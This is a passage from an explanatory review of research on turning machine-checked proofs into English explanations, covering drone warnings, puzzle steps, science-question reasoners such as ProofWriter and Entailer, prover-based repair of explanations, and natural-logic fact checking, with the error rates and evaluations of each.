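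The nine models include GPT-4.1-mini, SmolLM3-3B (a small model with three billion parameters) and two versions of Llama. All nine date from 2024 or 2025 and are much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

### From a proof to a warning

In the main published example, a drone called d has a damaged rotor. In simplified English, with each statement above its reasons, the proof runs:

```
Drone d is at warning level 5 now
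    It has been at warning level 5 for two seconds
        There is a warning about d
            There is a warning of damage to d
                d has rotor damage
                    part p1 is a rotor of d and is damaged
                d is at risk of physical damage
                    d is out of balance
```

One student wrote, "Warning! Propeller p1 has detached and drone d is unbalanced!" This gives the pilot both causes in ten words. The published part of the proof shows that the rotor was damaged but not that it came off, so readers of the paper can't tell whether "detached" comes from a deeper step or the student added it.

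SmolLM3-3B's message attributes the drone's damage warning to "warningofdronedamage(d)" and its warning level to "warning(d)". At 22 words it is too long, and it contains program names that mean nothing to a pilot. It also gives no cause, because each reason merely restates that there is a warning. The message is faithful to the proof, since it contradicts nothing in it, but it is useless to the pilot who has to land the drone.

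The choices of key steps differed in a similar way. The student and GPT-4.1-mini chose the step that derives the rotor damage and the step that derives the damage warning from its two causes. GPT-4o-mini and several other models chose the two steps about the warning level.

### How far a step is from the conclusion

To compare such choices across proofs, Jobanputra and colleagues measure a statement's depth, which is the number of steps from it to the final conclusion by the longest route. They divide this by the greatest depth in the proof and average the results over the chosen steps. Before averaging, scores range from 0 for the final conclusion to 1 for the deepest premise.

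A complete proof about an overheating drone shows how this works. Its deepest statement has depth 7.

| Statement | Depth | Depth ÷ 7 |
|---|---|---|
| The drone is at warning level 4 now | 0 | 0 |
| It is at warning level 4 for a longer period that includes now | 1 | 0.14 |
| It is at risk | 2 | 0.29 |
| It is at risk of internal damage | 3 | 0.43 |
| A temperature above 40 degrees puts it at this risk for the next ten time points | 4 | 0.57 |
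| Its internal temperature is 48 degrees | 5 | 0.71 |
| It is a drone for the whole period | 5 | 0.71 |
| Being a drone is permanent | 6 | 0.86 |
| It was a drone when the record began | 7 | 1 |

Suppose one writer chooses the longer warning and the statement that the drone is at risk. The average is (1/7 + 2/7) ÷ 2 = 0.21. Another writer chooses the effect of high temperature and the reading of 48 degrees, so the average is (4/7 + 5/7) ÷ 2 = 0.64. The second choice is much more useful to a pilot.

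The students' choices averaged about 0.4 and covered nearly the whole range from conclusion to premises. Most of the models chose steps close to the conclusion. The gap between students and models was widest for drones, where the students averaged at least 0.5. SmolLM3-3B, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B sometimes chose the conclusion itself as one of the steps that contributed most to it.

A deeper statement is not always a better choice. The deepest statement in the overheating proof is that the drone is a drone, which pilots don't need to be told. That branch also affects every other score. If the proof had listed "it is a drone for the whole period" as a fact, the deepest statement would have depth 5, and choosing the two temperature steps would score 0.9 instead of 0.64. The measure can show a general tendency over 150 proofs, but a score for a single proof means little. The human figure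 comes from only two people, and the expert's feedback had made their choices more alike.

### Human texts were both more faithful and more readable

Five people rated texts by the students and four of the models on scales from 1 to 5. One scale, "coverage", is close to completeness. A summary should include all the key steps and the conclusion, while a message needs only the conclusion and at least one main reason.

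| Writer | Summary: faithfulness | Summary: readability | Summary: coverage | Message: faithfulness | Message: coverage | Message: appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 4.80 | 4.35 | 4.80 | 4.96 | 4.47 | 4.59 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4.00 | 3.57 | 4.60 | 4.24 | 4.33 | 3.89 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.00 | 3.84 | 3.84 | 4.44 | 3.46 | 3.62 |
| Mistral-3.2-24B | 3.86 | 3.83 | 4.63 | 4.11 | 4.19 | 3.85 |
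| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.76 | 4.05 | 3.65 | 3.67 | 3.69 | 3.54 |

On the raters' scale, a faithfulness score of 4 means the text has only minor paraphrases, and a 3 means it has several weakly supported statements. The models' summaries were therefore mostly right but often contained slips. The raters agreed closely on faithfulness and fairly well on readability.

#### Typical errors

Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly wrote "equivalent" where the proof had only a one-way inclusion. Calling RMUG-S "equivalent" to an immortal human cell line, for example, would imply that every immortal human cell line is RMUG-S, including those from other patients. The Ulm program made the opposite mistake by reducing a definition to a one-way statement.

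Mistral-3.2-24B and GPT-4.1-mini often copied technical terms from the proof, which made their summaries harder to read. GPT-4.1-mini also tended to put a long reason before the main point, as in a message that began with the carrots in a shepherd's pie and only then mentioned the allergen label. Llama-3.3-70B's messages were sometimes too short, such as one that consisted only of "Cell derivation from Mus musculus" (the house mouse).

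Llama-3.1-8B's summaries scored among the best on automatic measures of similarity to the students' versions, but the raters found them the least faithful.

A program cannot easily replace the raters. Yang and colleagues could check their models' ontology proofs automatically because the models wrote each step in logical notation. On SNOMED CT, about 93% of o4-mini's correctly formatted derivations were valid from start to finish when the instructions included the inference rules. When Yang and colleagues put the axioms into English, they could no longer check the steps this way and measured only the format and the choice of axioms.

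#### Is there a trade-off?

The students' summaries scored highest on both faithfulness and readability. Faithfulness therefore did not have to come at the expense of readability, and the models had room to improve on both at once.

Four averages are too few to establish whether faithfulness conflicts with readability. There is weak evidence that it does, since Llama-3.1-8B was the least faithful and the most readable, while GPT-4.1-mini tied for the most faithful and was the least readable. However, Llama-3.3-70B was as faithful as GPT-4.1-mini and easier to read. The models' errors aren't evidence of a conflict. A writer who understands a technical term can usually replace it without losing accuracy, and "equivalent to" is no easier to read than "a kind of".

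There is better evidence that a writer can gain faithfulness by saying less. Llama-3.3-70B's messages were the most faithful of any model's but had the lowest coverage. A message as short as the one about the mouse can hardly misstate a proof, but the student has to work out what follows. A high faithfulness score therefore means little unless the text also covers the main points.

An expert had coached the students, while the models saw at most one example of a good summary or message. The comparison therefore shows that better texts are possible, but not that people in general would write them. The raters stood in for the intended readers, so the study did not measure how well a sixth-grader or a pilot would understand the texts. Because every proof was valid, the study also could not test whether explanations help people notice faulty reasoning.

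### Do late steps make messages worse?

Jobanputra and colleagues conclude that the preference for steps near the conclusion makes messages less suitable for their readers. Their direct evidence is a small study in which one expert rated messages for 20 drone cases where a model had chosen such steps. The models wrote some of the messages in the same conversation in which they had chosen steps and written a summary, so they could see their earlier answers. They wrote the other messages separately.

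| Model | Late steps, one conversation | Late steps, separate message | All subjects, five raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 3.40 | 3.80 | 3.89 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.50 | 2.60 | 3.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.10 | 3.10 | 3.54 |
| Mistral-3.2-24B | 4.10 | 4.20 | 3.85 |

Three of the models scored lower in these cases than in the general ratings, but Mistral-3.2-24B scored higher. The comparison is also uneven, because the last column comes from different raters and includes biology and recipes. The scores might be low because the expert was strict or because writing for pilots is difficult. In a matched comparison, the same expert would rate drone messages by the same model, some written after it chose late steps and others after it chose earlier ones.

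Comparing the two ways of writing partly tests whether a model's choice of steps spoiled its message. If it did, messages written with those steps in view should be clearly worse than those written separately. GPT-4.1-mini's were 0.4 points worse, but for the other three models the difference was 0.1 or zero. More likely, a model that overlooks the causes when it chooses steps also overlooks them when it writes.

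SmolLM3-3B's choices were the closest to the students' in average depth, yet its messages were the worst or nearly the worst of the nine by the automatic measures. These measures are crude, but they provide no evidence that a model with deeper choices writes better messages.

The expert study is more convincing about what was wrong with the messages, which often included details such as the warning level but left out one or more causes. A pilot can do more about a damaged rotor than about a "level 5". The students never mentioned a warning level in their drone messages or chose a step containing one.

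### Full proofs compared with premises alone

If late steps make messages worse, removing all the intermediate steps might help. In the 2026 follow-up, Jobanputra and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini and Mistral-3.2-24B either the full proof or only the premises in its justification. Seven experts then compared the messages in pairs.

| Subject | Pairs | Full proof better | Premises alone better | Tie or no majority |
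|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 40 | 17.5% | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Recipes | 40 | 20.0% | 17.5% | 62.5% |
| Drones | 40 | 82.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% |

In one biology case, the message based on the full proof was "D-392MG cells are cancer models and immortal, making them cancer cell lines." All five experts whose ratings are reported preferred the message based on the premises, which mentioned glioblastoma, a type of brain cancer. The later steps of the proof used a general category in place of the specific disease, so the result fits the idea that models rely too much on late steps.

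In the drone cases, a late step can be the right one to report, even though this is the subject where the students chose the deepest steps. From the premises alone, a model wrote, "Warning! Drone near rock at position x9y13 with high speed at current time". With the full proof, it wrote that the drone was "at risk of crash due to proximity to a static rock ahead". The coordinates come from the bottom of the proof, while the risk of a crash, which the pilot most needs to know about, is presumably an intermediate conclusion. A step's usefulness depends on what the reader has to do, and its distance from the conclusion is only a rough guide.

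#### What newer models might change

The follow-up used two of the 2025 models again, so it doesn't show how late-2026 models would do, though they probably make far fewer mistakes like the false "equivalent". In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) studied translation in the opposite direction, from English statements into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. GPT-5.2, as judge, accepted 83% of the translations by each of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of those it had produced itself in a single attempt. A review of the newer models' 54 rejected translations found only four real translation errors.

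This is strong evidence that newer models are better at preserving a statement's logical meaning. Choosing what to tell a pilot is a different skill, and a model could translate every step of the rotor proof correctly and still begin its explanation with the warning level.

### Imprecise wording for obvious steps

Short proofs can cause trouble too. *Explaining Hitori Puzzles* (Pacheco, Somenzi and colleagues, 2025) used language models to explain single steps in a number puzzle. The player shades cells in a grid so that no unshaded number repeats in a row or column, no two shaded cells share an edge, and the unshaded cells stay connected.

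A solver called Z3 proves whether each cell is shaded. For one five-by-five puzzle, its proof of the whole solution was 82,438 characters long. Pacheco and colleagues therefore prove one cell at a time, starting with those that have the shortest proofs, so that later proofs can use the earlier results. The single-cell proofs for that puzzle averaged 159 characters. Their tool shows a picture when a step depends on the unshaded cells staying connected, and a language model explains the other steps in words.

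This is part of the puzzle, with dots for numbers that don't matter here:

```
         column 2   column 3   column 4   column 5
row 1       ?          3          .          3
row 2       3          .          .          3
```

The cell between the two 3s in row 1 must stay unshaded because at least one of those 3s has to be shaded, and shaded cells cannot touch. ChatGPT-4o generated the published examples, including the explanation that shading the middle cell "would allow both 3s on either side to remain unshaded". Shading it would actually force them to remain unshaded, and this matters because merely allowing that wouldn't break a rule.

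The proof for the cell marked with a question mark is longer. If that cell were shaded, its neighbours in column 3 and row 2, both 3s, would have to be unshaded. The other 3 in each row would then have to be shaded, but those two cells touch. ChatGPT-4o wrote that the lower of these two cells "must remain unshaded", and in the next line treated it as shaded. Its conclusion was still correct, so checking only the final answer would miss the contradiction between those two lines.

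For the main test, Pacheco and colleagues had a different model, DeepSeek R1, explain 275 steps from 55 puzzles. The researchers themselves rated the explanations from 1 to 5. Correctness averaged 2.96 or 3.34 for trivial steps, depending on how much of the puzzle's history the model saw, and about 4.4 for complex ones. Clarity averaged about 4.3 for both, so a reader could not easily have told from clarity that the explanations of trivial steps were less accurate.

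Pacheco and colleagues suggest that the model overthought the short proofs, and that the examples in its instructions were more like the complex steps. But some of the gap may come from the raters, because different pairs judged the trivial and the complex steps. The two who judged the trivial steps differed considerably, with average correctness scores of 2.6 and 3.56. The test may also be smaller than it looks, since each rater's averages for a single condition are multiples of 0.04, as they would be if that person had rated 25 explanations per condition.

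Even so, the examples show that a language model can incorrectly explain a step that is obvious to a reader. A fixed sentence would be safer than a generated one for a pattern as common as the cell between two equal numbers.

### Proofs rewritten to train other models

In *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (October 2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues used a language model to rewrite proofs for other language models to train on. They wanted to show small models several ways of reaching the same answer.

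For logic problems, ProofTeller starts with Prover9, a theorem prover that assumes the opposite of what it has to prove and looks for a contradiction. ProofTeller also rephrases the premises in equivalent forms, for instance by turning "if A then B" into "if not B then not A", or changes their order, which can lead Prover9 to a different proof of the same conclusion. A language model then turns each proof into English. ProofTeller instructs the model to write flowing prose without numbered steps, as if explaining to a smart friend, and to sometimes begin with the conclusion and sometimes build up from the premises.

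Liu and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 8,000 such texts, then trained them further by rewarding only correct final answers. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems, the models then answered 65.4%, 78.3% and 75.6% correctly. The best results from other kinds of training text were 65.0%, 75.6% and 75.2%, so the gain was clear only for the second model.

Liu and colleagues describe the reasoning in their training texts as provably correct, but Prover9 guarantees only the symbolic proof, and they describe no check of the English against it. If the language model contradicted itself partway through a text, as ChatGPT-4o did in the puzzle, the text could still go into the training data. Because the model is asked for variety, a text may also reason forward from the premises when Prover9 argued by contradiction. That may be harmless in training, but it would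 mislead a person who wanted to know how Prover9 reached its answer.

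## Science questions: proofs written in English by a language model

A language model can misstate a finished proof when translating it from logic into English. Some researchers avoided this translation by having the model reason in English from the start, so every premise and conclusion is an ordinary sentence. (Some fact-checking systems instead build their proofs from relations between words.) The drawback of reasoning in English is that each step comes from a neural network rather than a logical reasoner, so it can be invalid.

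ProofWriter (2020) and Entailer (2022), both from the Allen Institute for AI, are early systems of this kind. Language models have since become far more capable and now routinely write out their reasoning in English before they answer. The older systems are still instructive because their designers tried to make the answer depend on the written reasoning.

### Why Charlie is quiet

Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, trained a language model to answer questions from a list of English facts and rules. In their main example, the question is whether Charlie is quiet. The list includes the facts that Charlie is blue and that he is big. It also includes the rules that blue people are kind, that kind people are young, and that people who are both big and young are quiet. The proof has three steps:

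```
Charlie is blue
---------------- blue people are kind
Charlie is kind
---------------- kind people are young
Charlie is young       Charlie is big
-------------------------------------- big and young people are quiet
           Charlie is quiet
```

A program generated most of the test material from logical formulas, using sentence patterns. Being blue has no real-world connection to being kind, so general knowledge doesn't help and the model has to use the rules.

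The same list states that Erin is young and that anyone young and not kind is big. None of the published sentences shows that Erin is kind. If missing facts count as false, as they did in Chat-80, Erin is big and therefore quiet. If they count as unknown, nobody can tell whether Erin is big. Tafjord and colleagues tested the model under both conventions.

### A whole proof or one step at a time

They also compared two ways of producing a proof. In the all-at-once method, the model writes the answer and the complete proof in a single output. In the iterative method, the model writes one new conclusion, such as "Charlie is kind", that follows from a single rule, along with the rule and facts it used. A program adds the conclusion to the list and runs the model again, until the model produces no new conclusions. The program then looks for "Charlie is quiet" among the conclusions and assembles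 the proof from the recorded steps.

On proofs no deeper than those in training, both methods did well. The difference appeared when Tafjord and colleagues trained the models on questions that needed proofs up to three steps deep and tested them on questions that needed five:

| Proofs five steps deep | All at once | Iterative |
|---|---|---|
| **Missing facts count as false** | | |
| Correct answers | 72.9% | 98.9% |
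| Correct proofs | 27.4% | 87.8% |
| **Missing facts count as unknown** | | |
| Correct answers | 93.7% | 98.8% |
| Correct proofs | 35.1% | 86.4% |

Under the second convention, the all-at-once model gave the right answer without a correct proof on at least 58% of the questions. The model wrote each answer before its proof, so the proof could not have influenced the answer.

In the iterative method, the program answers "true" only if the model has derived the statement, and the proof consists of the steps the model took to derive it. Tafjord and colleagues call such a proof faithful, meaning that it shows how the system reached its answer. A faithful proof can still be wrong. If the model had wrongly concluded that Charlie was kind, the proof would include that mistake, and a reader could find it.

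After generating a proof all at once, the same model can check whether each step holds. This works only because ProofWriter's proofs include the intermediate conclusions, which PRover, an earlier system, left out. Of the five-step proofs in the last row of the table, 35.1% were correct, but only 16.4% were both correct and confirmed by this check.

Faithfulness in this sense doesn't extend to what happens within a single step. The model names the rule that blue people are kind, but a neural network produced both the conclusion and the name of the rule, and the record doesn't show how. The iterative method also does unnecessary work, because it derives everything it can about Charlie, Erin and everyone else before it looks for the answer.

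### Entailer: premises from the model itself

ProofWriter receives all its facts with the question, but a school science question usually comes without any. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, had a language model supply the premises as well. One question asks whether a magnet will stick to a belt buckle, a wooden table, a plastic cup or a paper plate. Entailer works backwards from the possible answers:

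1. It turns each option into a statement, such as "A magnet will stick to a belt buckle."
2. The model writes premises that might together entail the statement.
3. The model scores each premise from 0 to 1 for whether it is true, and scores the step for whether the premises entail the statement. Multiplying these scores gives the score of the proof.
4. Entailer repeats this to get several candidate proofs and keeps the best.
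5. It tries to prove each premise in the same way, but keeps the new proof only if it scores higher than the premise did on its own.
6. It chooses the option with the highest-scoring proof.

For the belt buckle, Entailer produced the chain below. The scores are invented to show the calculation, and each is the model's direct score for that statement:

```
A magnet will stick to a belt buckle            0.70
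    A magnet will stick to magnetic metals      0.98
    A belt buckle is sometimes magnetic         0.80
        A belt buckle is made of metal          0.96
        Metal is sometimes magnetic             0.97
```

Suppose the lower step scores 0.98 and the upper one 0.95. The proof that a buckle is sometimes magnetic then scores 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.98 = 0.91. This is more than 0.80, so Entailer keeps the proof. The proof of the answer scores 0.98 × 0.91 × 0.95 = 0.85, and Entailer compares this with the best proofs for the table, the cup and the plate.

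The chain is persuasive but isn't strictly a proof, because the fact that metal is sometimes magnetic doesn't entail that the metal in this buckle is. Tafjord and colleagues count a step as valid if a person would typically make the inference, a looser standard that they acknowledge is imprecise.

#### Accuracy and clarity

Choosing answers by their proofs neither reduced accuracy nor clearly improved it. On 500 questions from OBQA, a set of science questions, Entailer answered 75.2% correctly, the same as when its model scored the options directly. On 557 questions from another set, QuaRTz, it answered 75.4% correctly, compared with 74.1% for direct scoring. Entailer took about six minutes per question. In 2022, much larger models were already scoring around 90% on OBQA when given worked examples.

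Six people from the institute then rated Entailer's one-step proofs for 100 questions, alongside explanations by Macaw, another question-answering system. They judged that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70% of Entailer's proofs and 34% of Macaw's explanations. They preferred Entailer's version in 57% of cases and Macaw's in 23%.

All 100 answers were correct, however, so the ratings don't show whether Entailer's proofs of wrong answers were any less clear.

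### Dependent, believed and true

Tafjord and colleagues call Entailer's chains both faithful and truthful. By "truthful" they mean that the model believes the premises, and by "believes" they mean only that it answers "yes" when asked whether a statement is true. The premises can still be false, so it helps to separate three properties:

| Property | Example of failure |
|---|---|
| The answer depends on the proof | A variant of Entailer chose whichever answer had the highest score of either kind, direct or from a proof. On 16.8% of OBQA questions, it chose an answer that did not have the best proof. |
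| The model believes the premises | An early version that did not check its premises could argue that a rabbit has six legs because animals have six legs. |
| The premises are true | Entailer accepted that plants grow closer together as water becomes scarcer, to conserve it. |

Entailer's main version has the first property because the proof scores decide the answer. Its self-checks are meant to ensure the second, but the model sometimes accepts contradictory statements, which makes its beliefs unclear. The procedure does nothing to ensure the third. The raters judged about 90% of the premises correct, but this figure again covers only proofs of correct answers.

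A chain can also fail because a step is bad. Tafjord and colleagues examined 51 OBQA questions that the model answered correctly when asked directly but incorrectly through a proof. They attributed 33% of these errors to false beliefs, 47% to bad reasoning and 20% to faulty questions. One chain assumes what it has to prove: new leaves begin to grow in the fall because old leaves begin to fall and new leaves begin to grow. Another applies a general rule to an exception: seeds are often inside fruits and a strawberry is a fruit, so seeds are often inside a strawberry.

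A reader who knows the subject can catch such errors because they appear in the chain. Tafjord and colleagues imagine a user who sees "Copper is magnetic" in a proof that a magnet attracts a penny, corrects that statement and gets the right answer. They did not test this with Entailer's users.

### Explanation-Refiner: using a prover to repair the English

Entailer uses the same model to write a step and to check it. Explanation-Refiner, introduced in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024), uses an external theorem prover for the check. It starts with an English explanation, usually written by a person, and tests whether the explanation entails the conclusion.

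A language model translates the explanation into axioms and the conclusion into a theorem. It also drafts a proof for Isabelle, a program that checks formal proofs. If Isabelle rejects a step, the system gives the failed step and the related sentences back to the language model, which rewrites the explanation. The system repeats this up to ten times.

In one example, a bartender "dressed in all black" is making a drink, and the explanation has to show that there is a person in black. In shortened form, the three versions were:

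| Version | Explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A bartender, who is a person, is wearing black. | fails |
| First repair | Bartenders are people. Anyone wearing black is in black. | fails |
| Second repair | Bartenders are people. Anyone dressed in black is in black. | passes |

The original explanation failed because the language model translated it as "some bartender is a person wearing black", from which Isabelle could not conclude that the bartender in the scene is a person. The first repair fixed this with a general rule about bartenders. It still failed because the scene's formula contained "dress" and the new rule contained "wearing", which Isabelle treats as unrelated names. The second repair made the words in the formulas match. This did not improve the explanation, since no human reader would have needed the change.

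#### How many explanations passed

Quan and colleagues tested 300 explanations, 100 from each of three collections. In 2025 they published an improved system, Faithful-Refiner, and tested it on the same collections. These are the shares of explanations that passed before and after repair, with the best language model in each study:

| Collection | Explanation-Refiner with GPT-4 | Faithful-Refiner with DeepSeek-V3 |
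|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (everyday scenes, one sentence) | 36% → 84% | 41% → 95% |
| QASC (science, usually two sentences) | 12% → 55% | 17% → 90% |
| WorldTree (science, up to 16 sentences) | 2% → 37% | 7% → 73% |

The later gains did not come only from a better language model. With DeepSeek-V3, the older system reached 69%, 38% and 31%.

A good explanation can still fail if the language model writes a faulty formula or Isabelle finds no proof in time, so the low starting figures don't mean that people's explanations were nearly all bad. In the 2025 tests, the older system initially passed 31% of the e-SNLI explanations with GPT-4o and 13% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Both models were given the same explanations, so the difference must come from their translations and proofs.

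Some repairs do add information a reader might want. One QASC explanation had to show that some viruses have a coating of phospholipids, which are a kind of fat. It included the fact that some viruses have an envelope of phospholipids and proteins, but not that an envelope is a coating. Faithful-Refiner added the missing fact, and the proof then succeeded.

An explanation can pass the prover even if its added sentences are false, so people checked the explanations that Explanation-Refiner had repaired with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found factual errors only in QASC, in about 2% of the explanations for each model. One false sentence defined all tetrapods as having four limbs, although snakes are tetrapods. Some repaired explanations, especially the longer ones, merely restated the conclusion.

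### What the prover checked

In the 2025 follow-up, *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues tried to make the translation itself more reliable. (NLI, or natural language inference, is the task of deciding whether one text follows from another.) The language model first analyses the grammar of each sentence, and later checks words such as "all" and "some" in its formulas against real-world knowledge. Another check uses the prover to look for a contradiction in the axioms. If the prover finds one, the axioms are useless as evidence, because contradictory axioms entail everything.

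One of their published successes shows what these checks can miss. The conclusion is that a forest fire would cause deer to die or leave a woodland. The explanation includes the sentence "Natural disasters can cause animals to leave an environment." In the version that passed, the corresponding axiom is, in simplified notation:

∀x∀y∀z (NaturalDisaster(x) ∧ Animal(y) ∧ Environment(z) → Leaves(y, z))

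This means that if there is a natural disaster anywhere, every animal leaves every environment. For example, a flood in Brazil would make every animal leave the forests of Norway. The axiom drops the word "can" and any requirement that the disaster happen where the animal lives. The version that passed also left out causing, which the first version had mentioned.

The formula for the conclusion has changed too. It requires only that, given a forest fire, a deer and a woodland, the deer dies or leaves, whether or not the fire is the cause. Isabelle correctly proved this formula from the axioms, but the English sentences a reader sees support only the claim that a forest fire *could* make deer leave, not that it *would*. Read strictly, the English explanation does not entail its conclusion, even though the system marked it as valid.

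Translation errors can therefore affect the result in either direction:

| Translation error | Possible effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It makes a premise too strong | An inadequate explanation passes | "can cause animals to leave" becomes "all animals leave" |
| It makes the conclusion too weak | An inadequate explanation passes | "would cause deer to leave" becomes "deer leave" |
| It uses two names for one thing | An adequate explanation fails | "wearing" and "dressed" |

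A failed check leads to another round of repair, so an error of the last kind is likely to be noticed. The other two kinds make the proof easier, and the system stops once it has a proof. Repeated repair could even favour these errors, because a translation that is too strong is more likely to pass the check.

#### How common the errors are

Quan and colleagues found evidence that the prover does not detect such errors. When they removed the check on "all" and "some", DeepSeek-V3's share of valid explanations hardly changed, rising from 90% to 93% on QASC and falling from 73% to 70% on WorldTree. But people who inspected samples of 100 translations found more such errors, up by 10 percentage points to 35% on QASC and by 7 points to 38% on WorldTree. The samples came from all rounds of repair, so these figures are not error rates for the explanations that passed.

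Their automatic measure of translation quality is less convincing. One program turns each formula back into rough English, and another compares the wording with the original sentence. The new system averaged 0.79, 0.78 and 0.60 on the three collections, where 1 means a perfect match. But in their own example, a formula for "The boy is inside of the building" that leaves out the building still scores 0.81, which is higher than all three averages.

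### From explanations to chains of thought

A modern language model's written reasoning, often called a chain of thought, resembles an Entailer proof without the separate checks. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach of Explanation-Refiner to such reasoning. It translates each step into logic and uses the solver Z3 to test whether the step follows from what came before. If a step doesn't follow, a language model looks for a missing premise in the question, a supplied document or common sense. VeriCoT then shows the premise in English and labels its source.

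In their example, another Charlie was born in 2005, and one reasoning step is that he is at most 18 in 2023. VeriCoT adds the unstated premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth, so a reader can judge that premise without having to notice that it was missing. If the step had put Charlie's age at "at most 15", Z3 could report only that the step doesn't follow, because the premise rules out only ages above 18. Feng and colleagues mistakenly write that Z3 would find a contradiction, which shows how easily people misjudge such formulas.

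On the ProofWriter questions, VeriCoT passed 45.2% of the reasoning chains written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, compared with 14.8% for an adapted Explanation-Refiner. Of the chains that VeriCoT passed, 94.1% had the right answer, against 75.8% of all chains, so a pass was a useful sign that the answer was right. It was a weaker sign on biomedical questions, where only a quarter of the chains passed, and 84.3% of those had the right answer, against 81.4% of all chains. These accuracy figures cover the final answers, not the translations. VeriCoT can prove that the formulas follow from the premises, but Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot guarantee that the English reasoning or the premises are correct.

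Newer models still make mistakes in individual steps. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* describes a proof by GPT-5.2 that starts from "B if and only if A" and from B. To derive A, the model needs "if B then A", but it cites the rule that gives "if A then B". The conclusion follows from the premises, so checking only the conclusion would miss the error. Yang and colleagues found that the complexity of the logic affected models' performance more than whether the statements were in English or formal notation.

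### Checking the translation

Much of the recent work on this problem therefore checks the translation instead of the proof. *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026), which reuses the method of Quan and colleagues, addresses the smaller problem that the same theory can pass one prover run and fail the next. It takes a majority vote over repeated runs, which makes the verdict more stable, but a wrong formula can still pass every vote.

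For mathematics, *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) combines several checks. A language model compares the formal statement with the original, and another check translates the formal statement back into ordinary language. Another test looks for proofs that succeed only because the statement is vacuous, for example because its conditions can never hold. The paper also uses a numerical test, which suits formulas about numbers but would not help with statements about deer.

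*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) checks a language model's formulas with a conventional grammar program and Z3, so the check doesn't rely on a language model's judgement. The grammar program works out the possible meanings of an English sentence, and Z3 tests whether the language model's formula is equivalent to one of them. If the sentence is ambiguous, like the question put to Chat-80 about arms exports, FOL-Proof accepts a formula for any of its readings.

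Clark and Katz also tested language models as judges, on 2,000 long sentences paired with correct or slightly altered formulas. The best judge accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but rejected only 49.9% of the altered ones. FOL-Proof made no mistakes on this test. The language models were small, with around seven billion parameters or fewer. The Lean study showed that the newest large models translate far better.

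Strict checking reduces the number of questions answered. When Clark and Katz let a reasoner answer ProofWriter questions only if FOL-Proof had approved every sentence, all its answers were right, but it answered just 25.5% of the questions. Without the check, the reasoner answered 40.7% of the questions correctly using the best single model's translations, and about one in eight of its answers was wrong.

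Even an approved formula may not mean what a reader takes the sentence to mean. For sentences of the form "Some snake is not venomous", FOL-Proof accepted a formula meaning that no snake is venomous. The grammar program allows that reading, in which "not" applies to the whole sentence, but hardly any English speaker would choose it.

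## Fact checking: can readers predict the verdict from the proof?

Explanation-Refiner could prove the wrong formula because a language model first had to translate each sentence into logic. Natural logic avoids that step by comparing the phrases of English sentences directly. *ProoFVer* (Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos, 2021) used it to check claims against sentences from Wikipedia. The system's verdict is that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or does not contain enough information. It gave the right verdict on about 79% of the test claims in FEVER, a large set of claims that people wrote by altering facts from Wikipedia. This was the highest accuracy on the FEVER leaderboard at the time.

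### Comparing a claim with the evidence, phrase by phrase

A neural network splits the claim into phrases, pairs each one with a phrase from the evidence and labels the pair with one of six relations. It must copy the claim's phrases in order and take the evidence phrases from the retrieved sentences, so it cannot invent wording.

A simple program called a state machine then turns the labels into a verdict. It is always in one of a few states, starting with "supported", and changes state by fixed rules as it reads the labels from left to right.

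| Relation | When it holds | Evidence phrase / claim phrase | "Supported" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The phrases mean the same | "born" / "was born" | supported |
| Forward entailment | The claim phrase follows from the evidence phrase | "is a professional football club" / "is a football team" | supported |
| Reverse entailment | The evidence phrase is too general | "is a book" / "is a novel" | not enough information |
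| Negation | Exactly one of the two is true | "is not a short story" / "is a short story" | refuted |
| Alternation | Both cannot be true, but both can be false | "is a novel" / "is a short story" | refuted |
| Independence | None of the above | "attracting" / "feeds" | not enough information |

Once the machine is in the state "refuted", equivalence leaves it there and a negation takes it back to "supported", because two negations cancel out. A second alternation leads to "not enough information". For example, if a pet is not a dog, and no dog is a cat, the pet may or may not be a cat. The machine can never leave that state, as Strong, Aly and Vlachos (2024) point out in describing a later system of this kind in *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models*.

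One of ProoFVer's claims is that the film *No Country for Old Men* "was selected as the best of 2007 by the grave digger". The evidence says that the National Board of Review selected it. The machine goes through four pairs:

| Claim phrase | Evidence phrase | Relation | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Country for Old Men | No Country for Old Men | equivalence | supported |
| was selected | selected | equivalence | supported |
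| as the best of 2007 | as the best of 2007 | equivalence | supported |
| by the grave digger | National Board of Review | alternation | refuted |

FEVER counts "refuted" as the correct verdict, but strictly the evidence doesn't refute the claim, since a gravedigger could have picked the same film as the Board. That verdict depends on the last label, which treats a gravedigger and the Board as mutually exclusive.

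The verdict depends only on the labels, so the proof is faithful to the system. But a neural network assigned the labels, and the proof doesn't explain why it assigned them. The same was true of the individual steps in ProofWriter.

### Replacing the symbols with English phrases

ProoFVer writes the relations as mathematical symbols. For a test with readers, Krishna and colleagues replaced them with short phrases. Equivalence became "Equivalent Spans" (a span is a stretch of text), and reverse entailment became "Incomplete Evidence". Participants read that the evidence span "refutes" the claim span when the relation was negation, and that it "contradicts" the claim span when the relation was alternation.

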